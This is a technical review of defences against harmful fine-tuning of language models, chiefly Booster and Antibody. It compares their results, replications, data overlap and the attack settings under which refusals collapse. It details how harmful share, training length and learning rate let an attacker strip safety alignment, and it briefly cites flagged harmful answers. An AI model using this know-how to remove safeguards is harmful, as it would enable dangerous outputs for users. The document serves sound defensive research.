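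The comparison tables contain errors that call for some caution. In the mixed attacks on Gemma2-9B, Vaccine and NPO have identical scores at every harmful ratio, which is very unlikely for two different methods. The averages for Booster and RepNoise on all-harmful data are also swapped between two tables. These errors are in the baseline results, and CTRAP's lead over the baselines in the all-harmful test is too large for swapped rows to explain.

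Yi and colleagues also report that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning, and treat this as a sign that the model has collapsed. By their definition the loss should fall, because a model that produces only "error" has a low collapse loss. They may have plotted the ordinary loss on general conversations instead. The sample output is clearer evidence of collapse. When asked for the worst curse words in the United States, the attacked CTRAP model began a sentence and then repeated "error" until the end.

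On purely ordinary data, CTRAP's average accuracy was close to SFT's on all three tasks, although it lost three points on GSM8K mathematics with Qwen2-7B. The method takes about 2.8 times as long as SFT in the alignment stage and uses 6.72 GB more memory.

CTRAP is sensitive to the length of its simulated step, *α*. With 100 harmful examples, its harmful score was 2.20 at *α* = 0.1, 12.20 at 0.01 and 10.80 at 0.5. The score varied less with *λ*, staying between 4.20 and 6.90 for values from 0.01 to 0.5, but it reached 12.20 at *λ* = 1. With the same default settings, CTRAP scored 4.20 in the test of *λ* and 2.20 in the test of *α*, so differences of two points mean little.

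The trap could also hurt customers who upload harmful examples by accident, such as the customer who builds a companion chatbot from private messages. A defence that only keeps the model from learning those examples would leave this customer with a working chatbot, but CTRAP might not. The main results give task accuracy for ordinary data and harmful scores for mixed data, so the quality of a model trained on mixed data is unclear. The mixed attacks also used SST2, whose answers are single words. An attacker could instead add ordinary conversations, which would train the model directly against repeating "error". *Antibody* describes SEAM, another defence from 2025, as the same general kind of trap.

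### Antibody and the flatness of harmful loss

Antibody keeps Booster's penalty but derives it from flatness. *Antibody* defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as

*s*(*w*) = *h*(*w*) − min *h*(*v*), taken over all weights *v* within a distance *ρ* of *w*.

Sharpness is the largest fall in harmful loss that a change to the weights of length *ρ* or less could produce. The stated goal is to find, among the weights where sharpness is lowest, those with the lowest alignment loss. This goal ranks flatness above refusal, whereas Booster adds the two together.

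Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Antibody takes one normalized gradient step of length *ρ*. Sharpness then becomes *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − *ρ*∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖), which is Booster's attenuation penalty with *ρ* in place of *α*. Both methods set this length to 0.1. If the penalty strength is also constant, the update is the same as Booster's. This equivalence follows directly by substitution, and the Antibody paper states it in a remark.

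The sharpness definition also gives a better reason for deleting the term that Booster drops from its gradient. By the envelope theorem, the gradient of a minimum like the one in *s*(*w*) is the gradient of *h* at the lowest point, with no extra term for how that point moves as *w* changes. Booster's update therefore approximates the gradient of the exact sharpness, with some error because its single step does not land precisely on the lowest point.

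### A penalty strength for every step

Antibody's main change to the penalty is a strength, *λ*_t, that it recalculates at each training step. Write *F* for the gradient of the alignment loss and *S* for the gradient of the sharpness. The method looks for the update direction *δ* closest to *F* that still reduces sharpness by a required amount:

minimize ½‖*F* − *δ*‖² subject to *S* · *δ* ≥ *a*_t.

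If *F* already meets the condition, then *δ* = *F* and no penalty is necessary. Otherwise the smallest change that meets it is to add a multiple of *S*. Putting *δ* = *F* + *λ*_t*S* into *S* · *δ* = *a*_t and solving gives

*λ*_t = max{ 0, (*a*_t − *S* · *F*) / ‖*S*‖² }.

Antibody sets *a*_t = *ξ*‖*S*‖² with *ξ* = 5, so the formula simplifies to *λ*_t = max{0, *ξ* − *S* · *F*/‖*S*‖²}. When the two gradients are perpendicular, *λ*_t is 5, the same as Booster's default *λ*.

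In the earlier two-weight example, *S* was (0.071, 0.283) and the alignment gradient was (−1, −0.5). The two gradients oppose each other, so *λ*_t rises to about 7.5. If the alignment gradient were (1, 1), which already reduces sharpness, *λ*_t would fall to about 0.84.

When *λ*_t is above zero, the formula replaces the part of the alignment gradient that lies along *S* with *ξS*. The update therefore loses any progress towards refusal that would sharpen the harmful loss, however strong that progress is.

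Antibody's rule can go wrong in the one-weight toy model of refusal. At *w* = −2, the alignment gradient is 0.12 and the penalty's gradient is −0.011. Booster with *λ* = 5 still moves the model towards refusal, but Antibody's rule sets *λ*_t to about 16, and the update becomes 5 × (−0.011), which moves the model towards compliance. The rule removes the whole alignment gradient because, with only one weight, all of it lies along *S*. A real model has billions of weights and most of its alignment gradient probably lies in other directions, but the example shows that the rule gives flatness strict priority.

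According to the paper, each sufficiently small update is guaranteed to reduce sharpness if it is a plain gradient step and uses the exact gradient of the sharpness. The experiments use AdamW and estimate both gradients from small batches, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice.

### Why small harmful gradients should help

Antibody's theoretical argument concerns how a fine-tuning step on a training example changes the loss on a test example. To a first approximation, the change is −*η* times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients. The paper breaks this product down by token and uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two examples by comparing how the model's outputs for them depend on its weights.

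Training on a mathematics problem should lower the loss on other mathematics problems and leave the loss on harmful answers almost unchanged. Refusals then survive as long as the harmful examples in the batch contribute almost nothing. This argument assumes that ordinary and harmful examples are dissimilar, so it does not explain cases where ordinary data alone weakens refusals.

The researchers checked the assumption about small contributions by measuring each example's gradient just before fine-tuning. In the model aligned with Antibody, harmful examples had smaller gradients than they did in an SFT model, and smaller gradients than ordinary examples in the same data. In the SFT model, harmful gradients were large relative to ordinary ones. This is the most direct evidence that a penalty like Booster's flattens harmful loss as intended, but it covers only the starting weights.

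### Refusing after the step, and weighting the customer's data

Booster does not check whether the model would still refuse after the simulated step. Antibody adds that check with a refusal loss, the loss on harmful prompts with generic refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request", computed at the trial weights. As in CTRAP, the added loss applies to a model that has already taken a harmful step, but it trains that model to refuse instead of to break. The full alignment objective is

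*f*(*w*) + *λ*_t *s*(*w*) + *λ*_refusal × refusal loss(*w* − *ρ*∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖),

with *λ*_refusal = 0.05. Antibody treats the simulated step as fixed when it computes the gradient of the refusal loss.

The method also acts in the fine-tuning stage, at some extra cost for every customer. For each of the customer's examples, it compares the probability the model gives to the customer's answer with the probability it gives to a generic refusal:

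score = log [ probability of the answer / probability of a refusal ].

An aligned model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples should get low scores. A softmax then turns the scores in a batch into weights that sum to one. In a batch of 15 ordinary examples scoring 2 and one harmful example scoring −3, the softmax gives the harmful example a weight of about 0.00045. This is less than a hundredth of the 0.0625 it would get under equal weighting.

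Antibody recalculates the weights at each step, so they depend on the model continuing to prefer refusals as it trains. The refusal loss is there mainly to preserve that preference. The scheme could also penalize legitimate data that an aligned model tends to refuse, such as a toxicology course's questions about poisons.

The researchers tested the scores on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples from outside BeaverTails. These examples scored lower than the ordinary ones before fine-tuning, and the gap widened afterwards. This suggests that the weighting works on unfamiliar data, but the researchers do not report how harmful the resulting model was in this test.

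### Which parts of Antibody do the work

The paper adds the components one at a time on GSM8K, with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 20% of them harmful. The last row comes from the paper's separate comparison of methods in the same setting.

| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Penalty with adaptive *λ*_t | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| The same, plus weighting | 4.44 | 13.83 |
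| The same, plus refusal loss (full Antibody) | 1.24 | 15.07 |
| Booster, constant *λ* | 9.06 | 16.27 |

Each component lowers the harmful score, but the adaptive penalty alone does worse than plain Booster. This conflicts with the paper's other test of *λ*_t, where adding the adaptive rule to Booster helped on AGNEWS and, according to the paper, consistently across tasks. The model in the second row should be the same as Booster with an adaptive *λ*, so it should have scored below 9.06 on GSM8K.

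The paper tests Antibody without the refusal loss twice, with scores of 4.44 and 5.06. Random variation between runs could explain the four-point gap between 13.02 and 9.06 only if it were much larger than the difference between those two scores. A difference in settings could also explain the gap, but the paper does not identify one. The evidence that the adaptive rule improves on Booster is therefore strongest on AGNEWS and contradictory on GSM8K.

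The adaptive rule for *λ* matters little once the other components are in place. Full Antibody had harmful scores of 2.15 on GSM8K, 1.62 on AGNEWS and 1.91 on SST2 with a constant *λ*, and 1.24, 1.24 and 1.48 with the adaptive rule. Each score is based on 699 prompts, so the largest difference is about six answers. Most of Antibody's advantage over Booster comes from the weighting and the refusal loss.

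The refusal loss does less without the weighting. The researchers added it to Booster and varied the number of GSM8K fine-tuning examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1.62 | 9.06 | 31.76 | 39.49 | 44.49 |
| Booster with refusal loss | 1.71 | 5.34 | 28.90 | 41.82 | 48.45 |

It helped at 1,000 and 1,500 examples but slightly hurt at 2,000 and above. One simulated step may be too short to teach the model to keep refusing after a long attack, which would agree with TAR's results on simulation length. Within Antibody, by contrast, the refusal loss lowered the harmful score on all three tasks. Including this loss matters more than its exact weight, since raising *λ*_refusal from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the score on GSM8K only from 1.24 to 1.72.

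A provider could also combine existing methods into a two-stage defence. The researchers aligned models with Booster and then fine-tuned them with Lisa. The table gives averages over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K.

| Model | Booster + Lisa, harmful score | Antibody, harmful score | Booster + Lisa, accuracy | Antibody, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.84 | 1.32 | 62.57 | 65.24 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.67 | 0.72 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
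| Gemma2-9B | 2.72 | 4.71 | 78.71 | 79.16 |

Booster combined with a fine-tuning-stage defence protects about as well as Antibody. The combination is safer on Gemma2-9B, mostly because Antibody scored 11.30 there on SST2. A provider that already uses Booster would therefore gain most of Antibody's protection by adding such a defence. Antibody's clearest advantage is its accuracy on Llama2-7B.

Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, where answers are open-ended. Its harmful score was 24.18, compared with 36.91 for Booster and 11.44 for Lisa alone. Training lasted 100 epochs on this task, five times as long as on the others, and the researchers ran the experiment only once. The longer training may have weakened the refusals that the weights depend on, or the weights may separate harmful examples less cleanly from varied conversation than from film reviews and mathematics problems.

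## Results against small doses of harmful data

Huang and colleagues tested Booster with the default attack described earlier, which uses 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and trains for 20 epochs in batches of ten at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. AlpacaEval has too little training data for this, so there they used 700 examples and trained for 100 epochs. Later papers have largely copied the default settings.

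The Booster paper uses the same template for every prompt in alignment, fine-tuning and testing, so its results don't show whether refusals survive a change of format. It tunes the main settings of Vaccine and Lisa by grid search, which makes it less likely that Booster's lead comes from poor tuning of those two methods.

### Raising the share of harmful data

The first test varies the share of harmful examples while keeping the total at 1,000. The model is Llama2-7B, the customer's task is SST2, and the table gives harmful scores.

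| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.30 | 21.90 | 33.70 | 49.30 | 61.70 | 90.39 |
| RepNoise | 1.20 | 20.70 | 32.10 | 45.60 | 55.50 | 92.38 |
| Vaccine | 1.30 | 12.10 | 28.30 | 44.10 | 55.20 | 92.91 |
| Lisa | 0.90 | 14.50 | 23.70 | 31.20 | 39.10 | 91.13 |
| Booster | 1.90 | 4.80 | 8.30 | 14.20 | 25.50 | 93.03 |

Booster has the lowest score whenever the data contains harmful examples. When the data contains none, Booster has the highest score, but it gave 19 flagged answers and SFT gave 13, a difference that chance could easily produce.

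Booster's scores also climb faster as the share grows. Drawing straight lines between SFT's scores gives a rough estimate of how many harmful examples would do the same damage to an undefended model. Booster's score of 8.30 after 100 harmful examples matches what about 17 would do to the SFT model, and its 25.50 after 200 matches about 65. By this estimate, harmful examples are about a sixth as effective against Booster at a 10% share and about a third as effective at 20%. The 10% figure is less certain because there is no SFT measurement between 0 and 50 harmful examples.

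Booster's average accuracy is 2.64 points above SFT's, but nearly all of that gap comes from the run without harmful data, where Booster reached 92.89% and SFT 81.54%. At the other four shares of harmful data, the average gap is 0.46 points, well within sampling error on 872 test sentences. Huang and colleagues conjecture that plain SFT overfits to refusing and so rejects some harmless requests, and that Booster's penalty prevents this. Hu and colleagues add that harmful examples in the customer's data act as counterexamples that undo some of the excess refusal, which would explain why SFT's accuracy rose ten points when 5% of the data was harmful.

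A rerun on GSM8K in *Antibody* supports only part of this. With no harmful data, Booster was again more accurate than SFT, at 16.53% against 12.23%. But SFT's accuracy fell as the harmful share grew, reaching 10.53% when a quarter of the data was harmful, so harmful examples did not restore its accuracy there. Booster kept its lead at every share.

### Four tasks

Huang and colleagues then ran the attack on four customer tasks, with the same Booster settings for each.

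| Task | SFT, harmful score | Lisa, harmful score | Booster, harmful score | SFT, accuracy | Lisa, accuracy | Booster, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.70 | 23.70 | 8.30 | 93.12 | 92.32 | 93.23 |
| AGNEWS | 30.70 | 16.80 | 7.10 | 85.90 | 83.20 | 87.20 |
| GSM8K | 14.80 | 5.10 | 6.40 | 15.20 | 12.00 | 17.10 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.70 | 14.30 | 36.70 | 45.67 | 41.35 | 45.19 |

Booster does best on SST2 and AGNEWS, where the correct answer is a short label. On GSM8K, Lisa's harmful score is slightly lower than Booster's, and Vaccine's is lower still, at 3.70. Lisa is less accurate, though, solving 51 fewer problems out of 1,000 than Booster.

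The GSM8K row probably describes a weaker attack than the other rows, because its harmful scores and accuracies for SFT and RepNoise are identical to those in Huang and colleagues' appendix for a 5% harmful share. At 10%, the harmful scores in the appendix are 23.20 for SFT, 10.50 for Vaccine, 10.00 for Lisa and 9.50 for Booster, so the three defences are about level. Averaged over shares from 5% to 20%, Lisa scores 10.38 and Booster 11.48, but Booster's accuracy is six points higher. Using Lisa and Booster together cut the average harmful score to 1.88, with an accuracy of 13.83% compared with 18.05% for Booster alone.

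On AlpacaEval, Booster barely works. Its score is four points below SFT's, slightly less than the sampling error on that difference. This is the only bad result among the four tasks, but it is especially important because only AlpacaEval has varied requests and free-form answers. A customer who wants a sarcastic chatbot, for example, has data much more like AlpacaEval than like film-review labels.

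The longer training is one likely cause, and may also be why Antibody scores poorly on this task. The AlpacaEval attack runs for 7,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the others. The ordinary examples could also matter, since training a model to answer all sorts of instructions helpfully may itself weaken refusals. Running SST2 for 100 epochs, or AlpacaEval for 20, would help separate the two effects, but neither Huang and colleagues nor *Antibody* reports such a comparison.

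### Three models

The next table gives results for the standard attack on three models. The GSM8K figures come from the appendix.

| Model | Task | SFT, harmful score | Booster, harmful score | SFT, accuracy | Booster, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | SST2 | 33.70 | 8.30 | 93.12 | 93.23 |
| Llama2-7B | GSM8K | 23.20 | 9.50 | 16.10 | 18.10 |
| Gemma2-9B | SST2 | 64.30 | 11.20 | 94.50 | 93.69 |
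| Gemma2-9B | GSM8K | 26.40 | 2.30 | 59.50 | 58.40 |
| Qwen2-7B | SST2 | 25.50 | 1.60 | 94.84 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 37.90 | 4.90 | 66.80 | 70.00 |

Booster brings the score below 12 for every combination, whatever the undefended model scores. Accuracy changes little, except for a gain of about three points with Qwen2-7B on GSM8K.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether alignment with Booster damages a model before any customer trains it. Aligned Gemma2-9B models solved 13.8% of GSM8K problems with SFT, 13.4% with Booster and 9.5% with Vaccine. The gap between SFT and Booster is too small to distinguish from chance, although one mathematics benchmark is a narrow test of general ability.

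### The replication in *Antibody*

The group that designed Booster produced all of these figures, apparently from single runs. Researchers at Monash University reran Booster as a baseline for their own method in *Antibody*. They used a harmful share of 20% and averaged each figure over three random seeds, except on AlpacaEval, which they ran once. They took their test prompts from a separate BeaverTails evaluation set.

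| Model | Task | SFT, harmful score | Booster, harmful score | SFT, accuracy | Booster, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | SST2 | 36.29 | 14.31 | 92.70 | 92.59 |
| Llama2-7B | AGNEWS | 34.57 | 15.88 | 85.40 | 86.70 |
| Llama2-7B | GSM8K | 23.94 | 9.06 | 10.90 | 16.27 |
| Llama2-7B | AlpacaEval | 39.48 | 36.91 | 61.43 | 65.24 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 14.54 | 2.19 | 64.66 | 68.63 |
| Gemma2-9B | SST2 | 40.77 | 28.47 | 94.11 | 94.15 |
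| Gemma2-9B | GSM8K | 32.05 | 22.13 | 56.73 | 58.97 |

The raw scores are not comparable with the original ones. For example, undefended Qwen2-7B on GSM8K scored 37.90 in the original evaluation with 10% harmful data and 14.54 here with 20%. One reason may be the larger batches of 16, which reduce the attack to 1,250 steps. The test prompts also differ.

A fairer comparison is the percentage by which Booster reduces SFT's harmful score at the same share of harmful data. On SST2 with 20% harmful data, the reduction was 59% in the original evaluation and 61% in the replication. On GSM8K, it was 57% and 62%. The replication confirms both the direction and size of the effect for Llama2-7B on these two tasks.

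GSM8K is also the one task for which both evaluations varied the share of harmful data.

| Harmful share | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 14.80 | 23.20 | 32.40 | 40.00 | – |
| Booster, original | 7.70 | 9.50 | 11.40 | 17.30 | – |
| SFT, replication | 10.68 | 15.59 | 19.06 | 23.94 | 27.85 |
| Booster, replication | 1.76 | 2.91 | 5.10 | 9.06 | 13.49 |

In the replication, Booster cuts the harmful score by 84% when 5% of the data is harmful and by 52% when 25% is. As the harmful share grows, the undefended model's score rises most at the start, while Booster's barely rises at first and then climbs faster. This fits the earlier argument that the penalty protects best when ordinary examples make up most of each batch.

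The AlpacaEval failure also replicated, with Booster only 2.57 points below SFT. That task makes Lisa's average over the four tasks lower than Booster's, 15.29 against 19.04, but Lisa's average accuracy is also four points lower.

The original evaluation and the replication disagree most on Gemma2-9B. On GSM8K, Booster cut the model's harmful score from 26.40 to 2.30 in the original, but only from 32.05 to 22.13 in the replication. Doubling the share of harmful data is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same doubling on Llama2-7B less than doubled Booster's score in the original evaluation. Batch size is also an unlikely explanation, because *Antibody* had to use the original's batch size of ten to fit this model in memory. Across SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, Booster removed 38% of SFT's average harmful score on Gemma2-9B, compared with 59% on Llama2-7B and 88% on Qwen2-7B.

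In the CTRAP evaluation, which Huang co-wrote, Booster also performed worst on Gemma2-9B when attacks were mixed with SST2. This may be because the default penalty strength and inner step size suit the model badly.

### Overlap between alignment, attack and test data

The replication used separate data because the usual alignment, attack and test sets overlap. Many papers on harmful fine-tuning, including Huang and colleagues', use a version of BeaverTails that Rosati and colleagues filtered and enriched. They take the alignment and attack examples from its training portion and the test prompts from its test portion. According to *Antibody*, Qi and colleagues had already pointed out the overlap in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Antibody* does not give the size of the overlap.

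Huang and colleagues state that the attacker's harmful examples differ from the defender's. The two sets can still share questions, because BeaverTails often pairs one question with several answers.

The effect on the published scores depends on which sets overlap:

- If test questions appear in the alignment data, the model has practised refusing those exact questions, and harmful scores come out too low for every method.
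- If test questions appear in the attack data, the model has practised answering them, and harmful scores come out too high, most of all for an undefended model.
- If the attacker's examples appear in the defender's harmful dataset, Booster has trained against the very steps the attack will take. This favours Booster and RepNoise over SFT and Vaccine, which never see harmful answers.

The last possibility, that Booster's advantage came mainly from access to the attacker's data, would most weaken the case for Booster, but the replication is evidence against it. If it were true, the advantage should have shrunk when the data were separate, but Booster still removed about the same proportion of Llama2-7B's harmful score.

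Vaccine, by contrast, scored 55.20 on SST2 in the original evaluation with 20% harmful data, a little better than SFT's 61.70. In the replication it scored 44.16, worse than SFT's 36.29. Overlap may have improved its original score, but the replication also trained Vaccine in an unusual way, merging its alignment LoRA into the model and starting a fresh one for fine-tuning. The two evaluations differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of overlap. Running the same evaluation with and without the shared questions, and changing nothing else, would isolate it.

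Tamirisa and colleagues found related problems with their own defence, TAR. In their first release, the test attacks presented data in orders already used to train the defence. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's protection against 1,000 steps of fine-tuning changed with the order. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated such an attack with five different orders, the protection held steady for 500 steps and then became much more variable. They also found that the harmless text meant to preserve TAR's general ability contained a significant amount of the material the defence was supposed to block, so they cleaned it and retrained their models. These findings don't bear directly on Booster, but they are a good reason to trust averages over several seeds more than single runs.

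### The Bayesian Data Scheduler's comparison

Hu and colleagues report much lower harmful scores for their Bayesian Data Scheduler, which weights the customer's examples during fine-tuning, than for Booster. On SST2, its harmful score averages 1.34 across harmful-data shares from 0% to 20%, compared with 10.94 for Booster, and its accuracy is slightly higher. On AlpacaEval, its harmful score is 2.30, compared with 36.70 for Booster.

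These comparisons add no new evidence about Booster, because they repeat the Booster paper's own figures. Hu and colleagues produced new results for Booster at higher harmful shares. It scored 40.60 at 30%, 68.40 at 40% and 77.20 at 50%, then stayed between 75 and 78 up to purely harmful data. That test included no undefended model, but Booster also ended up scoring 72 to 78 with badly chosen settings, so these scores are probably close to the worst possible on the test. On SST2, Booster's protection therefore seems to disappear between 30% and 50% harmful data. The Bayesian Data Scheduler stayed below 2 throughout.

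The overlap problem could affect the Bayesian Data Scheduler more than it affects Booster. The scheduler trains on safe answers from the same enriched version of BeaverTails during fine-tuning itself, so if that data includes test questions, the model would practise refusing them until fine-tuning ends. Such overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is very large. Lisa and the Bayesian Data Scheduler, the two defences with low AlpacaEval scores in these comparisons, both keep training on safe answers while the model learns the customer's task. Booster, Vaccine and RepNoise act only before fine-tuning, and all three score above 36.

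### What the harmful score leaves out

An answer can add to the harmful score whether or not it would help anyone do harm. Huang and colleagues print five models' answers to a question about how deep to bury a body to hide it from a cadaver dog. Booster's model refused. The other four answered, and the moderation model flagged all four answers under a single category that covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The depths they give differ by a factor of more than two, and one answer is worded as if the dog were to be buried. At least some of these answers must be wrong, yet each adds as much to the score as a correct one. Measuring the danger of a fine-tuned model would require checking whether its answers are accurate, and none of these comparisons does that.

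The score also ignores severity, so a flagged joke about someone's weight counts the same as instructions for a serious crime. The example in *Antibody* is a request for ways to insult someone's appearance without hurtful language. Booster's model answered with jokes about weight and height, and the moderation model flagged the answer under three of BeaverTails' categories, including the one that covers hate speech.

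A model with a low score may still comply with some kinds of harmful request. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, so 1,000 prompts would give about 70 per category if they were evenly spread. Booster's score of 8.30 after the standard attack means that 83 answers were flagged. Most of them could come from one category in which the model no longer refuses requests, or they could just as well be scattered across all 14. Neither paper breaks the score down by category.

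The test prompts also come from BeaverTails, the same collection as the alignment data and the moderation model. Hu and colleagues ran some attacks with harmful data from AdvBench and RealToxicityPrompts, but by their description of the metric, the test questions still came from BeaverTails. A model could therefore score well and still answer kinds of dangerous questions that BeaverTails rarely contains, such as detailed technical ones about weapons.

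The score also appears to have a ceiling of about 77, since nearly a quarter of answers pass as safe even when a model is fine-tuned only on harmful examples. Some BeaverTails questions probably have harmless answers, and the moderation model may miss some harmful ones. An answer that passes is therefore not necessarily a refusal, and a score of 40 means the model has lost rather more than 40% of its resistance.

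## Results as training steps, data and learning rates grow

The default attack on Booster uses 1,000 examples and 2,000 training steps. In tests, Booster's protection shrinks when the attacker uploads more examples, trains on them for longer or raises the learning rate.

### More fine-tuning examples

Huang and colleagues varied the total number of fine-tuning examples, *n*, on SST2 with Llama2-7B. They kept the default harmful share, batch size and number of epochs, so a larger *n* means both more harmful examples and more training steps. The table gives harmful scores.

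| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful examples | Steps | SFT | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 13.60 | 4.50 | 10.60 | 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 33.70 | 28.30 | 23.70 | 8.30 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 3,000 | 63.90 | 53.60 | 33.50 | 20.10 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 74.00 | 66.70 | 46.70 | 33.60 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 5,000 | 75.30 | 73.80 | 51.50 | 50.90 |

Booster has the lowest score at every dataset size, but its advantage over Lisa shrinks from 15 points at 1,000 examples to less than one at 2,500. The SFT model's score levels off near 75, close to the test's apparent ceiling, while Booster's is still rising, by 17 points over the last 500 examples.

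On SST2, Booster makes the attacker use about twice as much data to reach the same score. Booster's score at 2,000 examples is almost exactly SFT's at 1,000. By the same straight-line estimate used for the harmful share, Booster at 1,500 examples matches SFT at about 660, and Booster at 2,500 matches SFT at about 1,280. The extra data is a small obstacle, since 2,000 steps of fine-tuning took six minutes in Huang and colleagues' measurements.

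On GSM8K, Booster's score rose from 3.60 at 500 examples to 38.50 at 2,000, while SFT's rose from 10.60 to 58.60. By the same estimate, Booster matches SFT at about 800 examples when trained on 1,500, and at about 1,400 when trained on 2,000, so its advantage shrinks as the attack grows. The rerun in *Antibody*, with 20% harmful data, shows the same pattern, and Booster's score rose from 1.62 at 500 examples to 44.49 at 2,500.

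A provider could limit the size of uploads, but honest customers benefit from more data. Booster's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.70% with 500 examples to 21.30% with 2,000 in the original evaluation, and from 13.30% with 500 to 19.90% with 2,500 in the rerun.

### Harmful examples or training steps

Huang and colleagues' tests of *n* and of the harmful share include runs with the same number of harmful examples, which partly separates the two causes. For example, 1,000 examples with 20% harmful data and 2,000 examples with 10% both contain 200 harmful examples, and the model trains on each of them 20 times. The second run has more ordinary data and twice as many steps. The table compares such pairs.

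| Task | Harmful examples | Steps, shorter and longer run | SFT, shorter run | SFT, longer run | Booster, shorter run | Booster, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 13.60 | 21.90 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| SST2 | 150 | 2,000 and 3,000 | 49.30 | 63.90 | 14.20 | 20.10 |
| SST2 | 200 | 2,000 and 4,000 | 61.70 | 74.00 | 25.50 | 33.60 |
| GSM8K | 50 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 10.60 | 14.80 | 3.60 | 7.70 |
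| GSM8K | 150 | 2,000 and 3,000 | 32.40 | 41.60 | 11.40 | 18.10 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 2,000 and 4,000 | 40.00 | 58.60 | 17.30 | 38.50 |

The longer run has the higher harmful score in all 12 comparisons. So adding ordinary examples to a fixed number of harmful ones does not protect the model if it also makes training longer. On GSM8K with 200 harmful examples, Booster's harmful score more than doubles in the longer run. Each score comes from a single run, and the smallest gap is one point.

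### More epochs and higher learning rates

*Antibody* varies the number of epochs and the learning rate separately. In its default attack on GSM8K, 10 epochs take 625 steps and 100 epochs take 6,250, all on the same data. Over that range, Booster's harmful score increased significantly, while Antibody's stayed below 10.

Long training alone is therefore enough to weaken Booster on mathematics problems, which suggests that it partly caused Booster's failure on AlpacaEval. It explains Antibody's poor AlpacaEval result less well, because Antibody remained effective after 100 epochs in this test.

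Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Booster's harmful score climbed rapidly, while Antibody's began to rise significantly only at 10⁻⁴, ten times the default. The researchers list large learning rates as a limitation of their method. A rate of 10⁻⁴ is not extreme, since both defences use five times that rate during alignment. Both tests compare Booster only with Antibody, so they don't measure how much Booster still improves on an undefended model at each setting.

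A provider can avoid some of this by capping epochs and learning rates, although caps low enough to keep Booster effective might leave some customers with undertrained models. A developer who publishes the weights cannot impose any cap.

### Three epochs of purely harmful data

Zloczower and colleagues tested how defences hold up in that situation. They first sorted fifteen defences by the kind of attacker built into each training objective. Vaccine's objective includes a shift of limited size, while those of Booster, TAR and CTRAP include a short simulated attack. SEAM trains the model so that progress on harmful data damages its ordinary abilities. Every objective covers only a limited attacker, and nothing maintains the protection after release. They therefore predicted that each defence would weaken as the attacker kept training.

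They tested each of six defences on four chat models that were already aligned: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. The defences were Booster, Vaccine, CTRAP, VAA, SDD and an adapted unlearning method. VAA perturbs the weights and emphasises the safe examples on which the model does worst. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. The unlearning method seeks flat regions of the loss.

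The attacker trained LoRA matrices on 9,000 BeaverTails examples, all harmful, for three epochs, or 3,375 steps of eight examples each. Zloczower and colleagues repeated the attack at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They saved 21 checkpoints in each run, spaced closely at the start and widely later.

They measured harmfulness and general capability at every checkpoint. To measure harmfulness, a judge model called StrongREJECT gave each answer to 1,000 unseen BeaverTails prompts a score from 0 to 1, based on how useful it was for the harmful request. Booster's harmful score ignores usefulness. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total. Plots of either measure against the amount of training are called cost curves, because they show how much training an attacker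 needs to get a given result.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at the start, with a mean increase of 0.372. The comparison with undefended models is more informative, because the count of 72 includes any rise and the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Booster was one of the six, so three epochs had removed essentially all of its protection in that setting.

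In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defences delay the recovery of harmful behaviour, but this timing suggests the delay was often short.

VAA kept harmfulness on Zephyr at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, although the defended model's capability before the attack was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, but capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the resulting model would be of little use to an attacker who wants a capable one. Vaccine failed more clearly on Llama-2. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537.

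The attack trains the model on 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 2,000 in Booster's default attack, and it passes 2,000 after 250 steps. The two papers' learning rates also aren't comparable, because LoRA normally multiplies the product of its thin matrices by its alpha setting divided by the rank. That factor is 4/32, or 0.125, in Booster's experiments and 32/16, or 2, in this attack. The same change to the thin matrices therefore alters the model 16 times as much here, and even the lowest learning rate may produce a stronger attack than Booster's default.

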